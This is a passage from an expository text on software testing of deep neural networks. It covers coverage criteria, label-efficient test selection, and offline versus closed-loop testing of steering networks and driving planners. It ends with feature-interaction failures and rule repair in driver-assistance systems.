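Aghababaeyan and colleagues used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers, items of clothing, and ten classes of objects such as cats and trucks. They tested five network designs on these, in six pairs of network and dataset. For each pair they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more faults. Neuron coverage had a statistically significant positive correlation with faults in 2 of the 30 combinations of pair and test-set size. Across all seven coverage measures they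 tried, there was such a correlation in 18 of 210 combinations. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a real relationship, but it is too weak and irregular for testers to use in deciding when to stop.

### Why coverage once looked better, and what its defenders say

Earlier studies had reported that coverage was good at revealing faults. The studies that followed *DeepXplore* mostly tested this claim with adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network change its answer. (A verifier produces the same kind of image when it refutes local robustness.) *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the discrepancy. Adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images are sparse there. A program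 that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find faults whether or not it raises coverage, and its success is wrongly attributed to coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, rewarded an attack program for raising neuron coverage. Raising coverage produced tests that revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards a narrower set of classes. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, used coverage to generate new training images. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that the quality of the retrained models did not rise with coverage, and that an ordinary attack program was more effective.

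Defenders of coverage have made two kinds of reply. One is that the early measures counted the wrong things. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, identify the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions and use them to assess how varied a test set is in meaning. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to include this method in their study, but the software produced errors on several of their networks, and the errors remained unresolved after they contacted its developers. The weak correlations they found therefore don't apply to this method.

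The other, more modest reply is that measures based on a network's structure give more assurance when combined with measures that ignore the structure, as Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, provide a tool that reports six kinds of coverage, partly so that engineers can inspect what happens inside a network during testing. Used this way, coverage could hint at what a test set leaves out, even if high coverage doesn't show that the set is good.

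The dispute was still open in 2026. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues from the original analogy with program code and adds a measure of coverage by layer. In April 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues presented *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of another recent layer-by-layer criterion, at the main software engineering conference. Nine years after *DeepXplore*, testers of image networks have many adequacy measures but no agreed reason to trust any of them for deciding when to stop testing.

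### Which photographs to label

Testers who can't measure adequacy can still try to spend a fixed labelling budget well. Suppose a team testing a network that is 88% accurate has 10,000 unlabelled photographs but can afford to label only 100. The network would misclassify about 12 of a random 100, and some of those errors would have the same cause. The team would do better to label images that the network probably gets wrong, and in different ways.

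Feng and colleagues rank images by the network's uncertainty. For each image, a classifier outputs a probability for every class, p₁ to p_N, and the score is

*Gini uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)*

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random with the network's output probabilities would differ. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. At 0.5 each, it is 0.50, the maximum for two classes. The team runs the network on all 10,000 images and labels them in order, starting with the highest score.

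To test the ranking, Feng and colleagues measured how early in the list the wrong answers appeared, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best. A random order would average 0.5. On MNIST, ranking by uncertainty scored 0.984, and no coverage measure scored above 0.658. Sorting the images took under half a second.

The method misses confident mistakes. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99, the image scores only about 0.02, so it goes near the bottom of the list and nobody labels it. Such errors can be the most dangerous, because the rest of the system gets no warning.

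Geometric diversity avoids this problem by not using the tested network at all. A separate, widely used network, VGG-16, converts each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes properties such as shapes and colours. If V is a table with one row for each image in the set S, then

*G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)*

where det is the determinant and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. This equals the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two images, the shape is a parallelogram. With feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), its area is 1, so G is 1. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the two images are more alike, the area falls to 0.6 and G to 0.36. For two identical images, G is zero.

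In the experiment where coverage performed so poorly, geometric diversity correlated significantly and positively with the number of faults in all 30 combinations. The correlations were modest. On four of the six network-dataset pairs they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, which means that diversity accounts for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation in how the test sets rank by faults.

The method also risks circularity, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to sort the errors into faults. A test set that is diverse by VGG-16's measure might reach more clusters simply because the same network was used to form them. To check for this, they clustered all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and found that sets covering more of these clusters did not contain more faults. That is reassuring, but a fault count that didn't depend on VGG-16 would be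 a stronger check.

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate sets by mixing and altering them, to look for a set of images with both high uncertainty and high diversity. The table shows roughly how many of the 187 known distinct faults each method found in a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, the collection with cats and trucks. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

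| Method of choosing images | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 41 | 62 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 21 | 52 | 64 |
| Gini uncertainty | 54 | 99 | 122 |
| Uncertainty and diversity (DeepGD) | 59 | 107 | 131 |

Labelling 100 images chosen by DeepGD revealed almost as many faults as labelling 500 chosen at random. The other five pairs of network and dataset showed the same general pattern. With 100 labels, DeepGD found 39% to 59% of the faults that a set of that size could reveal, compared with 28% to 56% for Gini uncertainty, 4% to 25% for neuron coverage and 10% to 14% for random choice.

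Most of the saving comes from choosing images the network is uncertain about. DeepGD beat the next-best method by at most four percentage points, and on the clothing images with 100 labels it only matched Gini uncertainty. It is still a sensible default, because the next-best method varied. The evidence comes from small networks that were 83% to 88% accurate. The researchers deliberately trained some of them below their best so that retraining could improve them. It is unclear whether the saving would be as large for a network that is wrong once in 10,000 images, since its few errors may be ones it makes with high confidence.

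A set chosen in this way cannot show how reliable the network is. The network mislabeled at least 59 of DeepGD's 100 images, although it labels 83% of ordinary test images correctly. To estimate a failure rate, a team has to label a separate random sample, and the rarer the failures are, the larger that sample must be.

### Testing without labels

Metamorphic testing can avoid the need for labels, and it can check that an answer changes in a predictable way as well as that it stays the same. If a tester shifts a picture of a face ten pixels to the right, every key point the network reports should also move ten pixels right. The tester doesn't need to know where the points really are, so a single unlabelled photograph can supply dozens of tests.

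Ul Haq and colleagues describe several tools that make new test images from existing ones. DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, rotates and rescales images and adds effects such as rain. DeepRoad, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a generative network to make the altered images more realistic.

A network can pass such tests and still be wrong. If it places the corner of the mouth too high by the same amount in both pictures, the relation still holds. Counting every broken relation as a fault would also report faults that don't exist, because the altered image may no longer be a valid input. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of ten degrees, but after 180 degrees it is a 9, so the network should change its answer. Artificial fog can become so thick that no one could see the pedestrian in the picture.

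Small alterations to a photograph almost always keep it valid but explore little beyond the original, so testers who want to explore more must make larger changes, which are more likely to produce pictures that no camera would take. Ul Haq and colleagues consider the need to preserve the label an inherent limit on how much of the input space these methods can reach. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage led to less natural images, which shows that a program can also move towards invalid inputs if it is scored on something other than realism. A person can remove the invalid images, but checking each one takes about as much work as labelling it.

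Simulators reduce the problem without removing it. IEE's engineers limited head angles to 30 degrees in each direction because drivers rarely exceed that. Even so, the search found faces with key points in shadow, where the simulator gave exact positions for points that couldn't be reliably located from the image alone.

### Where the cost lies

Running an image network scales well to large numbers of inputs. Feng and colleagues consider the resources needed to run their networks negligible compared with those needed for labelling, and in the key-point study, drawing the face took up the six seconds per picture.

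A team can usually reuse its labels for every retrained version, but it can reuse fewer of them if it chooses images by the network's uncertainty. A retrained network is uncertain about different images, so a team that selects the 100 most uncertain images for each of twenty versions may have to label up to 2,000. Geometric diversity doesn't depend on the network, so a set chosen by diversity alone can serve every version. The team also has to label replacements for any test images it adds to the training data to correct a fault, because those images are no longer independent tests.

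Covering the input space scales worst of all. IEE's search varied only three angles and the choice of face. Trying every whole-degree combination of angles for all ten faces would require about 2.3 million pictures, which would take 158 days to draw at six seconds each. Adding ten positions for the light would extend that to more than four years. The search took only two hours because it concentrated on promising settings. But because it kept the light fixed, it could not find errors that occur only under other lighting, and faster computers would not have helped unless someone had also made the search vary the light.

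## Steering networks: the same model tested alone and in a simulated car

Unlike IEE's key-point network, a steering network affects the next image it receives, because the network's output turns the car and the camera turns with it. Model-level tests leave out this feedback because testers run the network on images from a drive that someone else steered and compare its steering angles with the correct ones. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested the same networks at the model and system levels to find out how much this omission matters.

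The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a 2016 competition held by Udacity, an online school. Each converts images from a front-facing camera into a steering angle, and none controls the brakes or the accelerator. They were trained on a 33,808-image video of a person driving. On a second video of 5,614 images, their average errors were about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees, which seems accurate enough to keep a car in its lane.

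### Two measures and their thresholds

For the model-level test, a commercial simulator called PreScan steers the car itself. It records n camera images and calculates the correct steering angle θ for each one from the shape of the road. The network then predicts an angle p for each image, and

*mean absolute steering error = (|θ₁ − p₁| + |θ₂ − p₂| + … + |θₙ − pₙ|) / n*

Ul Haq and colleagues express angles as fractions of 25 degrees. A network passes if its error is below 0.1, or 2.5 degrees.

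In the system-level test, the network steers a simulated car through the same scenario. PreScan draws an image, the network returns a steering angle, and PreScan moves the car and draws the next image from the new position. The measure is the car's maximum distance from the centre of its lane, divided by 1.5 metres, the distance at which the car has left the lane, and capped at 1. The threshold for failure is 0.7, or about one metre, so a car can fail without leaving its lane.

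To make the two thresholds comparable, the researchers considered a car travelling at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, so if it heads 2.5 degrees off course throughout, it ends up 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or about one metre, from its intended path. The conversion is rough because it treats a steering error as a fixed error in heading. If the front wheels of a typical car stayed turned 2.5 degrees too far, the car would follow a curve and end up about four metres off. The model-level threshold may therefore be too lenient, though Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it changes the counts but not the conclusion.

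### Ninety scenarios out of four billion

The researchers described a scenario by 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather, the car's speed and whether its fog lights are on. If each attribute had only two values, there would be 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion, and many attributes have more than two. One simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer. At 20 minutes each, simulating every combination would take one computer more than 160,000 years. A thousand computers would need about 163 years to test one version of one network.

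Ul Haq and colleagues settled for covering every pair of values, as the SMIRK team did, a rule called pairwise combinatorial coverage. With three attributes of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four scenarios cover all the pairs:

| Scenario | Road | Weather | Fog lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Sunny | Off |
| 2 | Straight | Rainy | On |
| 3 | Curved | Sunny | On |
| 4 | Curved | Rainy | Off |

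The saving becomes very large as attributes are added, because a single scenario with 32 attributes contains 496 pairs of values. Ninety scenarios were enough for the whole set. At 20 minutes per scenario, that is about 30 hours of simulation for each network.

As with SMIRK, the tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. For example, no scenario in the table has a rainy curve with the fog lights on. The share of scenarios that a car fails is also not an estimate of how often it would fail in ordinary traffic.

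### How often the two levels disagreed

| Network | Passed both tests | Passed alone, failed in the car | Failed alone, passed in the car | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The model-level and system-level results disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks, nearly always because a network passed the model-level test but failed in the simulated car. Ul Haq and colleagues also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if scenarios with larger steering errors always have larger departures from the lane centre, and 0 if there is no such tendency. It was positive but below 0.5 for all three networks.

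When a network failed a model-level test, the simulated car almost always failed too. The networks failed 76 of these tests, and the car failed in 74 of the same scenarios. In the other two, both measures were near their thresholds and the road was too short for the car to drift further.

A pass was much less informative. The car failed in 150 of the 194 scenarios (77%) where the network passed, only slightly below its 83% failure rate across all scenarios.

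That 83% is also the study's main weakness. The networks drove so badly in these conditions that calling every scenario a failure, without running any tests, would have matched the system-level result almost twice as often as the model-level test did. The study therefore can't show whether model-level tests can find the rare failures of a good network, which is what a manufacturer would want to know.

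### How small errors accumulate

In one scenario, the network's error was below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Such small errors can add up. At 30 km/h, a car pointing one degree too far to the right moves about 15 centimetres sideways every second, so it is 1.5 metres off after about ten seconds.

Mean absolute error, the model-level measure, can't distinguish a safe car from one that drifts to one side, because it ignores the direction of each error. A network that alternates between steering one degree too far right and one degree too far left scores one degree on this measure and stays near the centre. A network that always steers one degree too far right has the same score, but the car drifts to the right.

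Drifting also changes the input. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), the shorter study that the 2021 paper extends, describes how turning the car by some angle shifts the camera's field of view by the same angle a moment later, which changes the next image. After a few seconds of drift, the network receives pictures taken from the edge of the lane. A careful driver's video contains few such pictures, so the network may have had little training in how to recover, and a test on similar video doesn't check whether it can. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the general point that closed-loop tests score a network in situations its own driving led to, whereas model-level tests use situations from an expert's driving.

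Errors can build up like this only if the network's output affects its later inputs. Ul Haq and colleagues expect model-level testing to be enough for a network that warns the driver and never steers.

### An attempt to skip some of the simulations

Model-level tests would still save money if engineers knew the conditions in which to trust them. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to learn those conditions from the results. They used a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to find the attributes that most affected whether the two levels agreed. Then they ran extra scenarios to cover combinations of those attributes. They used a rule-learning program to turn all the results into rules of the form "if the road is curved, the levels disagree". Finally, they ran more scenarios that fitted each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

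Before the last step, one rule for Chauffeur, which predicted agreement on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right 90% of the time, with a margin of error of 18 points. Testing it on more scenarios lowered that figure to 71%. No other rule predicted agreement better, so an engineer who skipped simulation wherever this rule predicted agreement would get the wrong verdict in about three cases out of ten.

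The rules also didn't carry over from one network to another. On curved roads, the two levels disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed 55% of the time for Chauffeur, which steered so poorly on curves that both tests tended to reveal the problem. Komanda's rules involved rain and buildings, perhaps because Komanda uses the whole image while the other two use only the lower part. A team would thus have to learn new rules for each network, and possibly for each retrained version, by running the kind of simulations the rules were meant to avoid. The study used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Later methods mostly still rely on simulation but try to find failures in fewer runs. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) does this by concentrating on near misses.

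### A replication that found agreement

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the 2019 study in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had two main objections to the original design. First, PreScan's autopilot and the network follow different paths through a scenario, so the images in the model-level test differ from those the network receives just before it fails. Second, averaging errors over a whole scenario can hide a short burst of large errors among many seconds of good driving.

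The researchers trained new copies of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track, and further copies to drive a simulated version of the car and track. The training data included drives in which the car nearly left the road and a person steered it back. All the networks could complete the track without failing, so the researchers provoked failures by adding 18 kinds of distortion, such as blur and artificial fog, to the camera images.

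For each failure, the researchers calculated the steering error only over the last three seconds, or 63 images, before the car left the road. These images came from the network's own drive, so they had no correct steering angles attached. For each image, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's angle as the correct one.

With this method, the model-level and system-level results agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in simulation, and in 83% and 86% on the physical track. Agreement depended mostly on which images were used. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole scenarios instead, as in the original study, the model-level test missed many of the simulated failures. Their table lists 11 of 18 missed for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur, but the percentages in their text work out to 18 and 8.

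The replication is convincing evidence that large steering errors precede most failures, but much weaker evidence that model-level tests can replace system-level ones. Testers don't know which three seconds to examine until the car has left the road, so the method explains a failure that a closed-loop run has already found. The comparison was also easy, because every failing case had distorted images and every safe case had clean ones. It therefore did not test whether the method can distinguish distorted drives that end in failure from distorted drives that end safely. In an earlier study of the same kind of model car, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had themselves concluded that model-level testing alone is not viable, because similar steering predictions did not always produce similar driving in the simulator and on the real track.

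On the physical track, some false alarms occurred because the oracle counted a different driving style as an error. The network took a bend more sharply than the human driver, or began to turn a few images earlier, and still drove safely.

### Scores that predict driving better

Newer end-to-end driving models plan a path for the next few seconds instead of outputting a single steering angle. Testers have usually scored them by displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. This score can be badly misleading. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount that Li and colleagues showed a simple network could match the best displacement errors on a standard dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

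Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for driving models that other teams had tested both on recorded data and in closed loop. The closed-loop tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for driving too slowly. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the figures they print give about −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with seven models neither value is distinguishable from chance.

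The result was very different for NAVSIM, a benchmark that also uses recorded data but asks whether the planned path would be a good one. It follows the path for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and calculates

*score = C × D × (5T + 5P + 2K) / 12*

C falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and D falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake reduces the whole score to zero. T measures the safety margin before a possible collision, P the progress along the route and K the comfort of the ride. Across eight models, the rank correlation between this score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90.

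This is the best evidence against a general claim that tests on recorded data can't predict driving. The improvement came from a better oracle, since NAVSIM no longer penalises a safe path for differing from the human one. But the comparison covered only eight models, and the correlation is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while avoiding collisions had only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored above 97 out of 100 on avoiding collisions. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision result, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where its cautious driving was penalised as too slow.

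Two other approaches try to put back some of what recorded images leave out:

- Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker relation between the two levels than earlier studies had, using 36 long routes in CARLA. They then gave more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain. To measure the uncertainty, they ran the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and calculated how much the answers varied. This improved the correlation with driving results by more than 13%. Like the ranking by Gini uncertainty, it gives little weight to confident mistakes.
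- *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial views of a recorded scene, drawn in advance from positions that the car might have drifted to. The views don't depend on the planner's earlier answers, so testers can run them all in parallel. The results correlated strongly with closed-loop results for 83 planners.

Both approaches rank models, which is easier than finding the conditions in which one model fails. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) examined the harder task by applying disturbances to the sensor data of a camera-based model and a laser-based one, first on recorded data and then with a physical vehicle in the loop. For the camera model, the five disturbances that most increased the average squared steering error on recorded data included none of the five that caused the most failures in the vehicle, so an engineer who tried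 only those five in the vehicle would have missed the worst ones.

Comparing versions of one design is more promising. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which model-level error and closed-loop failure rates followed a regular mathematical curve as the company increased data and computing power within one family of models. The relation did not hold across different designs. A team that retrains the same design twenty times could therefore use recorded data to discard the weakest versions and simulate only the rest. That reduces V, the number of versions in the cost formula, but each remaining version still needs its full set of scenarios.

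## Driver-assistance features: faults that appear when parts are combined

Each of the three Udacity networks was the only program steering its car, but a car with driver assistance usually has several features, such as cruise control and emergency braking, that share the same brakes and accelerator. The car can crash even if every feature passes its own tests, because one feature's command can override another's. Engineers call it a feature interaction when one feature changes the behaviour of another. The problem is older than learned components, and telephone engineers held a workshop on it in 1994.

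Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for such failures in two versions of a self-driving system from IEE, the company that developed the driver-monitoring network. Both versions have the same four features:

| Feature | Requirement | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | The gap to the car ahead reaches the safe distance |
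| Sign recognition | Stop at stop signs | Speed never falls below 5 km/h after detection |
| Sign recognition | Respect speed limits | Speed exceeds the limit by 10 km/h or more |
| Pedestrian protection | Don't hit pedestrians | A collision |
| Emergency braking | Don't hit cars | A collision |

All four features can brake and accelerate, since the two that brake in emergencies also bring the car back up to speed afterwards. Cruise control and sign recognition can also steer. At every time step, an integration component collects the features' commands and selects which ones reach the car. Engineers write this component in ordinary code, as a set of rules.

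### A collision without a faulty feature

IEE kept its rules confidential in 2018, but the follow-up study, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020), prints a simplified selection. The program checks the rules in order, and the first one whose conditions hold puts a feature in control:

1. Pedestrian protection, if the car has detected a pedestrian and both the time to collision and the distance are below set thresholds.
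2. Emergency braking, if the time to collision is below its threshold and the car has detected an object that is not a pedestrian.
3. Cruise control, if the car ahead is driving faster.
4. Sign recognition, if the car is above the speed limit and close to the sign.
5. Sign recognition, if the car has detected a stop sign.

Suppose a car is following a slightly faster one at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Pedestrian protection immediately sends a command to brake. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop in about 14 metres, with 6 metres to spare. But suppose the distance threshold in rule 1 is 10 metres. Rule 1 doesn't apply until the car is that close, and rule 2 doesn't apply because the car has correctly recognised a pedestrian. Rule 3 therefore leaves cruise control in charge, and the car keeps its speed or accelerates. When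 pedestrian protection finally controls the brakes, the car is too close to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h.

Every feature in this example works as designed. The numbers are invented, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues cite too small a distance threshold as a typical fault. They also describe a less severe failure in one of IEE's actual systems. A car was following another at more than 50 km/h when it reached a 50 km/h sign. Cruise control had priority over sign recognition, so the car stayed above the limit.

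Engineers can't settle every conflict between features with a fixed ranking, such as always letting the hardest braking command through. When a traffic light is about to turn red, a car that brakes too hard may be hit from behind. Whether it can stop safely depends on its speed, the distance to the car behind, the layout of the road and the weather.

### A search aimed at the rules

In the 2018 study, nine values define a scenario: the starting positions and speeds of the cars and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. The PreScan simulator runs the system through it. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues wanted to find violations that the integration rules cause, as opposed to those that a faulty feature causes. They gave the search one objective for every combination of a branch in the rules and a safety requirement. At each time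 step, a scenario's score for an objective is

- *2 + B*, if the program does not execute the branch
- *1 + U*, if it executes the branch but does not unsafely override the feature responsible for the requirement
- *F*, if it does both

B measures how far the program was from taking the branch. U measures how far it was from an unsafe override, which means braking less hard, or accelerating harder, than the responsible feature commanded. F measures how far the car was from violating the requirement. Rescaling each raw distance x to x / (x + 1) keeps it below 1. The scenario's final score is the lowest score it reaches at any time step.

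For example, if the rules override pedestrian protection and the car passes 3 metres from the pedestrian, the score is 3/4. At half a metre the score is 1/3, and for a collision it is zero. If the car comes within half a metre without an unsafe override, the score is more than 1, because the near miss is more likely to come from a fault in the feature itself.

The search mixes and alters promising scenarios, much like the search for misplaced key points. A simulation can take a few minutes, so the search keeps only the scenario closest to achieving each remaining objective. In a preliminary trial, an existing algorithm that kept 50 scenarios needed more than 24 hours for ten rounds.

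To confirm that a failure came from an interaction, the researchers ran the same scenario again with only the responsible feature switched on. If the violation disappeared, they counted it. This gives a cheap and fairly objective oracle, since nobody has to judge who was at fault. They ran each version of the search 20 times on each system, for 12 hours at a time, and compared three kinds of objective:

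| What the objective rewards | Failures found, system 1 | Failures found, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branch coverage and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both, plus closeness to an unsafe override | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages per run. They count failing scenarios, several of which could come from the same faulty rule. The comparison is only between objectives, so it doesn't show how well a purely random search would have done.

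All the searches executed every branch of the rules, but the one that rewarded only coverage missed most of the known failures. A branch that gives cruise control priority is harmless on an empty road, so executing it once is little evidence that it is safe with a pedestrian ahead.

IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, chosen at random. They agreed that interactions had caused all four. They had not known about any of them, but could see how to change the rules to prevent them.

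### Repairing the rules automatically

The 2020 study tried to make such changes without an engineer. It used two IEE systems with the same four features, each with 204 rules. Their learned component, which recognised objects, was a support vector machine, an older kind of trained classifier. The developers had written nine test scenarios for one system, which failed four, and seven for the other, which failed two.

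The repair program, ARIEL, picks a suspicious condition, giving more weight to conditions that applied during the worst failures. It changes a threshold or an operator, or moves a rule up or down the order. It then reruns all the tests and keeps the new rules unless an earlier attempt is better. A full round of tests took 20 minutes on one system and 30 on the other, so ARIEL works on one candidate repair at a time.

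ARIEL produced rules that passed every test in all 20 runs on each system. This took an average of five hours on one system, enough for only about 15 rounds of testing, and eleven hours on the other, enough for about 22. With a limit of 16 hours, a standard method that develops ten candidates together never repaired either system completely, because it never got beyond its second round. Making several random changes at a time succeeded in 12 of 20 runs on one system and 5 of 20 on the other.

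When Ben Abdessalem and colleagues asked the engineers how they would fix the failures, the engineers nearly always proposed adding a rule for the situation that had failed. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they preferred those, because a longer list of rules is harder to maintain and extra rules can introduce new faults. ARIEL can't repair a fault caused by a missing rule.

The standard of success is weak, because passing nine tests is little evidence about 204 rules. In the published repair of the speeding failure, ARIEL moved the speed-limit rule above cruise control and made it apply further from the sign, but in the simplified list the stop-sign rule still ranks below cruise control. As printed, the repaired rules would let a car that is following a faster one drive past a stop sign. The full set of rules may prevent this, but a team that repairs rules automatically should search for failures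 again after each repair, which adds 12 hours.

### How the combinations grow

Four features form 6 pairs. They also form 4 groups of three and 1 group of four, which makes 11 combinations in which an interaction could arise. For n parts,

*pairs = n(n − 1)/2*,  *combinations of two or more = 2ⁿ − n − 1*

Driving systems can have many more parts than IEE's. *Towards ML Integration* (Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) reports that the perception part of such a system can easily contain more than 30 models. Thirty models form 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations of any size. Searching each pair for 12 hours would take one machine about seven months.

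These counts overstate the problem, because most models in a driving system never send competing commands to the brakes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain: sensors feed perception, perception feeds planning, and planning feeds control. A traffic-light detector and a lane detector may affect each other only through the planner that uses both. Testers who know how the models connect can skip many pairs, although in a long chain an early mistake can also pass through several models before it becomes visible.

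Finding the connections between models requires reading the code that links them. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this for Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*. They did so because researchers had studied models extensively but had no comprehensive picture of how a driving system's models relate to the "non-trivial code logic" around them. That code matters to testers because it can filter or override a model's output. For example, once SMIRK rejects an object, the object stays rejected.

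### Faults where one part hands over to the next

Competing commands are easy to describe because the conflict is visible. Other integration faults lie in the data that one part passes to another.

**Formats and timing.** Suppose a camera program stores each pixel as blue, green, red, but the network that receives them was trained on pixels stored as red, green, blue. A red traffic light then reaches the network as a blue one. Ordinary code often stops with an error when it receives the wrong type of data, but a network accepts any grid of numbers of the right size and returns an answer. Timing faults can also occur without an error message. If a camera network takes a tenth of a second longer than the radar and nobody corrects for the delay, a car travelling at 30 metres per second receives two positions for the same parked lorry, 3 metres apart.

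**Sensor fusion.** Driving systems combine camera, radar and laser measurements of the same object, often with a method called a Kalman filter. At its core is an average that gives more weight to measurements with less uncertainty. For two distances d₁ and d₂ with uncertainties s₁ and s₂,

*combined distance = (d₁/s₁² + d₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)*

Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres away. The laser scanner measures 40 metres and the camera network estimates 50, each with a stated uncertainty of half a metre. The combined distance is 45 metres, which is worse than the laser measurement alone. If the camera network had reported an uncertainty of 2 metres, the result would have been 40.6. Most of the combined error therefore arises because the network understates its uncertainty, which a model-level test misses if it scores only the distance. Combining measurements is still worthwhile because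 it reduces random errors. Two independent measurements, each with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, give a combined uncertainty of about 0.35. Engineers can also make the filter discard measurements that disagree strongly, but with only two sensors, the disagreement doesn't show which measurement is wrong.

Retraining one network can cause a fault when another network depends on its output. Suppose a pedestrian detector underestimates every distance by 10%, and a second network, which predicts where pedestrians will walk, was trained on the detector's output. The second network has learned to correct for the error, so it treats a reading of 18 metres as 20. Engineers then retrain the detector to remove the bias, and it correctly reports 20 metres. The second network still applies its correction and treats the pedestrian as about 22 metres away. The detector now does better in model-level tests,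 but the car is more likely to brake late.

This multiplies the number of versions to test (V in the cost formula). If a system has 30 models and engineers retrain each one monthly, they produce 360 new versions of the whole system a year. A team can save runs by testing a batch of new models together, but if the batch fails, the team has to find out which change caused the failure.

### Why researchers study this level less

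Only 2 of the 70 studies in Riccio and colleagues' review dealt with integration, partly because of a division of labour. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) point out that data scientists build the models and concentrate on them and their training data, while software engineers have traditionally concentrated on code that people write. Neither field concentrates on the connection between a model and the rest of a system. Peldszus and colleagues similarly call current methods "model-centric", with little attention to systems of interacting models.

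Limited access to integration rules is probably another obstacle. Anyone can download MNIST or a driving simulator, but a carmaker's integration rules are part of its product. The 2018 study depended on a partnership with IEE and could not publish the rules it tested, although the models from the 2020 study are available online.

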